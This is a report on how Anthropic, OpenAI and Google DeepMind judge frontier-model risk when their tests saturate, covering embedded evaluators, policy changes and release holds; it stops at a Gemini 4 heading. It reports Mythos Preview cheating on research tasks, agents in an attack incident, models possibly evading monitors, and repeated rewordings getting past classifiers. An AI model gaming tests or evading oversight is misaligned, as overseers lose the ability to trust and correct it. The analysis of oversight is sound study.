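
Embedding outside evaluators in an AI company is meant to give them enough time and access to examine a model's development as well as the finished product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls committing the company to the idea in September. He now also wants legislation to include it.

Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Readers of its reports therefore see only what Anthropic chooses to include. An embedded evaluator can see more of the evidence and tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusions.

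Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The team has six researchers, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

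Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

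METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free credits to use their models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but a smaller organisation might not be able to afford such an investigation without free credits from the company.

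### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to interview around 15 employees and review internal data. By comparison, the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI.

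METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of that acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR's estimate is close to the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but it is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. More access might narrow the range, but part of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks,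 which mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

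For both November publications, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Under the narrower terms it announced in October for embedded evaluators, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. If Anthropic keeps to these terms, later reports should contain more evidence, though the categories could still cover some of the most important information.

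### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are more limited. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

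Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The limit on using conversations could make it hard to report a problem that staff know about but that is barely documented in the company's records.

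Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Objections about independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors.

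Relying on a company's goodwill can also influence what an evaluator writes. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while writing their report on the Hugging Face incident, they kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this affected some of their judgment calls but that they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI also set the limits of that investigation, excluding the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems and the adequacy of its safeguards. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers objected that the investigators could not run the model mainly responsible. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make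 clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. However, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

METR's November review is some evidence against the objection that the group can't be independent, because METR published a view of the early warning threshold that was less comfortable for Anthropic. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have a government's legal powers behind them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. METR can report that a model may have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic decides whether to pause, add safeguards or carry on.

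## What has Anthropic done when its tests left the question open?

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of one of its junior researchers, but it could no longer determine this from the tests it had built for the purpose. It faced a similar problem with each stronger model that year, and changed how it justified its decisions as a result.

### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

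The policy then in force set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To test whether it could rule out that a model had reached this threshold, Anthropic used self-contained research tasks and estimated how many hours of expert work a given score on each task represented. In one task, the model had to make machine-learning code run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up counted as 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the usual supporting software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated most of these tests, so they no longer helped rule out the threshold. The gap between the two results also suggested that better tools might bring out still more ability.

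Anthropic instead asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better tools and software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

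The company's February Risk Report relied on the same survey, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises it on several grounds. One of the five people never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have answered "unlikely". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. It also told respondents that the survey would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical, based on its own research, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

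Anthropic argues that its staff are worth asking because they use the model on the work that the threshold describes, so their judgment may be a better guide than a fixed set of tasks. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Some of the five had also contradicted themselves, for example by answering that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

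The survey was therefore probably honest, but it was too coarse to show that the risk was very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this mainly on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. The evidence from public use came after the release, so it could not have justified releasing the model.

Anthropic released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it already used for models that might help people make known weapons. It also prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. This was the main extra step the next threshold would have required, so a mistake about whether the model had crossed that threshold would have mattered less. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised such reports so that it wouldn't have to depend on subjective judgments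 of ability.

The biology tests were also becoming too easy. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six of a set of short computational biology tasks. In a trial, PhD-level experts who used it to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus still averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Before the trial, Anthropic had lowered the error count that would trigger a warning from 4.5 to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The change made no difference, since 6.6 is well above both thresholds.

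Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company saw no significant danger in this for Opus 4.6, but recognised that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but wrote that the testing process "is breaking down" and is not on track to give reliable answers for the next generation of models.

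### A policy based on overall risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. Under the previous version, Anthropic had to determine whether each model had crossed a threshold for each danger, and crossing one triggered protections it had specified in advance. Under the new version, Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but it gives more weight to an overall judgment of risk. It publishes that judgment in regular Risk Reports, which cover all its current models and consider their abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the protections in place. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis.

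This system can work even when a test is saturated. If Anthropic can't tell whether a model is able to sabotage its work, it can still argue that the model is unlikely to try and that monitoring would probably catch it. But outsiders find it harder to tell when the company has broken its own rules. A threshold with a required response is fairly easy to check, whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether a risk is "very low".

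Anthropic also gave up its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow, and added that the effect would depend partly on how other companies reacted.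 Eleven had adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic loosened its policy just as its tests were failing. The Opus 4.6 system card predicted, "with high probability", that models in the near future could cross the threshold for automated research. Later that month, the new policy replaced that threshold with two others. The one for high-stakes sabotage opportunities is broader, since Anthropic thinks it covers several of its past models. The one for automated research is much harder to reach, because a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. Under the old threshold, it had to be able to replace one junior researcher.

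Moving the threshold made fairly little practical difference. Crossing the old one would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had and a written argument about misalignment that it was already preparing. The lost commitment to pause matters more, because it was the part of the policy that could have forced the company to stop. Some later changes made the policy stricter. According to Anthropic, since April 29 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

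### Mythos Preview: a conclusion held with less confidence

Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect. It had first run a 24-hour alignment review because signs during training suggested the model would be unusually capable. A day is long enough to find frequent or obvious problems, but not rare ones, and Anthropic later described reckless actions by early internal versions.

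Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks on April 7, six weeks after staff began using the model, and could be criticised for publishing late. The policy, as Anthropic quotes it, requires publication when the company releases a significantly more capable model, so by that wording the discussion was on time. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the danger that a model will misuse its access inside an organisation, and that danger had existed at Anthropic since February.

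The rule-out tests for automated research were by now of little use, as the scores on the tasks without a fixed maximum show.

| Task | Score matched to expert work | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up machine-learning code | 300× (40 hours) | 190×, or 427× with experimental software | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
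| Speeding up language-model training | above 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 34× | 52× |
| Training a four-legged robot | above 12 (4 hours) | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% (40 hours) | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview missed only the compiler mark, and Anthropic did not base its decision on any of these scores. The model also found two ways to cheat that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it trained its forecasting system on the data that the grader used. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

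The main evidence was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to being able to replace research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this conclusion after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, because the model did so well on any task precise enough to make a formal test.

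Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't hold one. Those five people were 28% of the group, compared with the five out of 16 (31%) who had given roughly comparable answers about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. The proportions were similar even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much larger advance than usual. With samples this small, the survey could easily have missed a real change, so it is weak evidence of how much closer the new model was to the threshold.

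To make its judgment easier to understand, Anthropic published examples of the model failing at real work. In one, a user asked for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, some after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own programming interface worked, though a single test would have settled the question. In a third, after optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of which reran identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance.

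These examples show poor judgment about when to check something and when to stop, a weakness the automated tests would have missed. But Anthropic chose them because they illustrated shortcomings, so they don't show how often the model fails or how often its human colleagues make similar mistakes. Anthropic anticipated the suggestion that better prompts would solve the problem, and said several employees had been working on such failures for months. An outside test had similar results. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was overconfident and tested its ideas too little. The testers gave it little time, so it might have done better with more.

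### Looking for acceleration

If AI were speeding up Anthropic's research dramatically, its models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic therefore built a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and compared the slopes:

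slope ratio = (points gained per year after the date) / (points gained per year before it)

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 20, the ratio would be 2. For the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose. Saturation had also weakened this substitute for the saturated tests. Most benchmarks were too easy to place the model precisely on the scale, so the uncertainty was large.

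A ratio near 1 would have been reassuring, because there would have been no acceleration for AI to have caused. The ratio was about 2 or more, so Anthropic had to explain the increase, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI was not responsible.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who attributed them to human research done without much help from AI. These interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September that, however long the company's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

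The second reason was that the index is backward-looking. Earlier models had helped build Mythos Preview, so the increase could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This is a sound reason not to treat the index as proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but it also means the index could not have shown that the model was below it.

Anthropic's third argument started from a staff estimate that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that a twofold speedup would take roughly ten times the productivity gain, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, this implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain would speed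 up progress by about 30%. With a power of 0.5, the same gain would double it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the estimated power, which is hard to check.

Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

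Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. That was a fair summary of the evidence, but it was soon out of date. By November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for most of the increase.

For sabotage, Anthropic no longer argued that the model lacked the ability. It separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. As a made-up example, if the chance of a serious attempt is one in 1,000 and monitoring would miss one attempt in ten, the chance of undetected harm is one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the two steps are unrelated. A model good at hiding its intentions might both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors, which would make the true risk higher.

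Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with this model, but thought the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

### Withheld because it could hack

Anthropic had decided that catastrophic risk was low, but it did not release Mythos Preview to the public because tests had clearly shown that the model was good at hacking. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark, on each of ten attempts. In another test, Anthropic gave it crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had earlier managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. The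 test left out some of the browser's defences, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer. Outside testers also found that it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

The strongest evidence came from real software. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. It was still unclear how much damage people would do with such a model, and whether safeguards could prevent that damage without also blocking the people who defend software.

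Anthropic states in its system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The previous version of the policy had no formal threshold for hacking at any level. One of Anthropic's most cautious release decisions of the year was therefore voluntary. This counts in the company's favour, but the policy would also have allowed it to release the model.

Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives access to selected organisations that maintain important software and restricts them to defensive work. This is meant to give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a model of similar ability. Classifiers monitor the partners' use of the model in three categories: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; riskier work with some legitimate purposes, such as developing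 an attack on a known flaw; and common tasks, such as looking for flaws. The classifiers don't block any of these uses, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers, so the project's safety depends largely on how well Anthropic chooses its partners and how quickly it notices misuse.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's latest warnings would bring new accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as marketing or seeking strict rules to protect its lead. A model too dangerous to sell does attract attention, but Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access. Outside testers also found the hacking ability, so the company did not simply invent the danger. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Neither side can prove what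 motivated this decision, and the case for restricting access doesn't depend on the motive.

### From inability to safeguards

Anthropic had always intended to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to prepare later models for general release. As of April, it planned to block clearly prohibited hacking requests in those models, and many or most of the riskier requests that might have a legitimate purpose. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version.

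Anthropic justified releasing Opus 4.6 partly by arguing that the model could not do certain things. For Fable 5, it argued that safeguards would stop most people from using the model's hacking abilities. The important tests therefore became attempts to get past the model's classifiers, rather than tests of its ability. Unlike saturated capability tests, these attempts can still produce a bad result that a laboratory can act on.

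Repeated attempts can still get past a classifier. Suppose it blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A laboratory therefore also has to notice repeated attempts and respond to them. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's measures include rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and several options for responding quickly when someone finds one.

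These safeguards create some problems for customers. For example, refusals and data-retention rules interfered with benchmark tests of Fable 5. Anthropic had finished an internal report by April on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Keeping records helps a company investigate misuse, but some customers don't want it to keep their data.

Anthropic continued to offer paired versions, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Pairing addresses misuse by outsiders, but it can do little about automated AI research, where the risk comes from Anthropic using the model itself. Anthropic still needed evidence of how much of that research the model could do, and METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 had not settled the question. Any further precautions would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

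### The holds of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, he disclosed three holds at Anthropic.

In the first case, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic was setting itself a higher standard before starting. No incident or suspected incident had caused the delay, and no test result could have, since there was no model to test yet.

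Anthropic had also examined its misuse classifiers, found them inadequate, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's statement that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required.

In the remaining hold, Anthropic limited its own internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This went further than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, after which staff began using the model widely.

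Some news reports treated these decisions as one. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also presents the training delay as a decision about release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly reports that the six weeks applied to pretraining. The distinction matters because a company that postpones a launch can still use the model internally to build the next one, whereas a delay to pretraining can slow the development of new abilities.

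Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. The delay could give Anthropic's safety staff useful time, but it would offset only a small part of a year's progress, even if every company delayed for as long.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining a group of models and be using its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a whistleblower might expose a false public claim, and that the company was making other sacrifices. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams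 that build its models. Those transfers are better evidence of changed priorities than a training run's start date, because they take people away from making models more capable. An embedded evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle whether the delay was real.

The commercial cost is also hard to judge. Anthropic made the announcement less than two weeks after its shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the share offering raised $81 billion. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the holds to do much harm, or they had other reasons to buy. The rise weakens the idea that Anthropic made a great financial sacrifice, though it doesn't show that the company acted for commercial reasons.

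Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He considers even its best practices inadequate for the systems it is trying to build. Amodei answers the wider charge by arguing that a company at the frontier can show others that careful development is possible, and that stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

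Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert review, but not for an uplift trial with laboratory work or a study like METR's of Anthropic's research. Anthropic says it will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

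## How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide under the same uncertainty?

Anthropic now relies mainly on an overall judgment of risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still attach specific duties to each capability threshold, so they need a rule for when tests can't show whether a model has crossed one. In that case, OpenAI treats the model as having crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind sets an alert level some way below each threshold and investigates when a model reaches that level.

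### OpenAI's precautionary rule

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model has High capability if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability if it could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to a company announcement covered in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI won't deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders, recommends the safeguards.

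In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and more work with outside experts. In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. With that wording, OpenAI committed to safeguards without claiming proof that the model had the ability. It applied the rule most clearly in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development.

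The argument for this rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, H the expected harm if it does and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 1% chance that the model has the ability is enough to justify them. Waiting for proof would make sense only if the burden were nearly as great as the harm. OpenAI gave no probability for Astra in August, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt triggers the rule.

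The rule becomes less informative as tests saturate. If OpenAI can rule out less with each generation, it will eventually have to put every new frontier model at the top level for every danger. Critical is already the highest level, so a model far better at hacking than Astra would get the same label. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the phrase "sufficiently minimise" leaves a lot of room for judgment.

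### Astra from August to September

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6, after a few days of results, and published it the next day. It paused internal work that used Astra but did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It had no such monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident a month earlier, which did not involve Astra.

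A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't establish that it met this definition, partly because the model might have been trained on the test's published flaws. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

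Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious page, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

This is strong evidence because it consists of successes, which poor elicitation can't explain. It is less clear whether it fully satisfies the definition, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's announcement describes expert work on one browser and one operating system. The company could have argued that this was too few and kept the model at High, but it chose the stricter reading. The August classification had also turned out to be right, though one case isn't enough to tell how often the rule would raise a false alarm.

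The Critical label delayed Astra's release but didn't stop it. The pause after the Hugging Face incident had already halted some of Astra's training for two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on August 28. The model was out by September 4, when *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) described a phased release that depended on trust in the user. That was less than a month after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

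OpenAI justified the release by its safeguards. On its tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring around the model. OpenAI also looks for patterns of abuse across the conversations of users it considers high-risk.

A second set of safeguards covers Astra misbehaving on its own. In one test, researchers watched how Astra responded when an automatic reviewer denied its actions, and it never tried to get around a denial. When Astra is in use, monitors read its reasoning and actions and can stop a task while it is running.

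Patience notes that Astra's system card records a real decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for misalignment. OpenAI is therefore relying on monitors that are getting weaker as its models improve. The company acknowledges that monitors can't replace good alignment, and its *Safety overview* reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI's evidence of good alignment comes largely from behavioural tests, which are vulnerable to evaluation awareness.

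OpenAI (2026) also changed some of the evidence after launch. It added results from updated alignment evaluations to the system card on September 22, and a week later it added an appendix on Dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra. These agents can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window, so a company needs to revisit its launch assessment when it finds a new use for a model.

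### Graded access to hacking skills

Most users can't use all of Astra's abilities. OpenAI planned to give the model's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that refuses much more, with even stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI measured Astra's published hacking results with Daybreak Blue access, so those results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model without a jailbreak.

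In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview after several weeks of attacks on its own safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*.

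With graded access, a single capability finding can lead to several release decisions. Releasing the public version depends mainly on whether its refusals and classifiers hold up, while releasing Daybreak Blue depends on whether OpenAI has picked trustworthy people and would notice a stolen account. Anthropic's paired Fable and Mythos models divide the risk in much the same way. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause innocent users more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including interruptions to long tasks unrelated to security.

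### Google's alarm below the danger line

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. For each area, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimum set of abilities that would make that harm possible. It then sets a lower alert threshold, intended to trigger early enough that a model won't pass the CCL before Google's next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the two a safety buffer.

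In an invented example, a model reaches the critical level when it can complete 80% of a set of realistic attacks. Google might set the alert at 60%, so that a model scoring 65% would get a closer look while still some way below the critical level. A real alert threshold can also draw on expert opinion and other information.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving a threshold after a model has reached it is reasonable when the test turns out to be easier than its designers thought, but outsiders can judge whether the move was justified only if the company publishes its reasons.

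In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks. One covers models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find and use facts about its own situation. Under a rule much like OpenAI's, a model reaches this second level when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

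The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would decide whether a model had reached the stealth level. The second omission is more serious because a "cannot rule out" standard is only as strict as the evidence a company accepts for ruling something out.

Google also differs from OpenAI on when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's Critical level applies throughout development for every danger it tracks. Google requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk from its own staff, though it protects the model's weights from theft at every stage. Under these rules, a model with Astra's hacking ability would not have needed misuse safeguards until Google released it outside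 the company. For automated research, Google also requires safeguards before high-risk internal deployment.

### What Google found in Gemini 4

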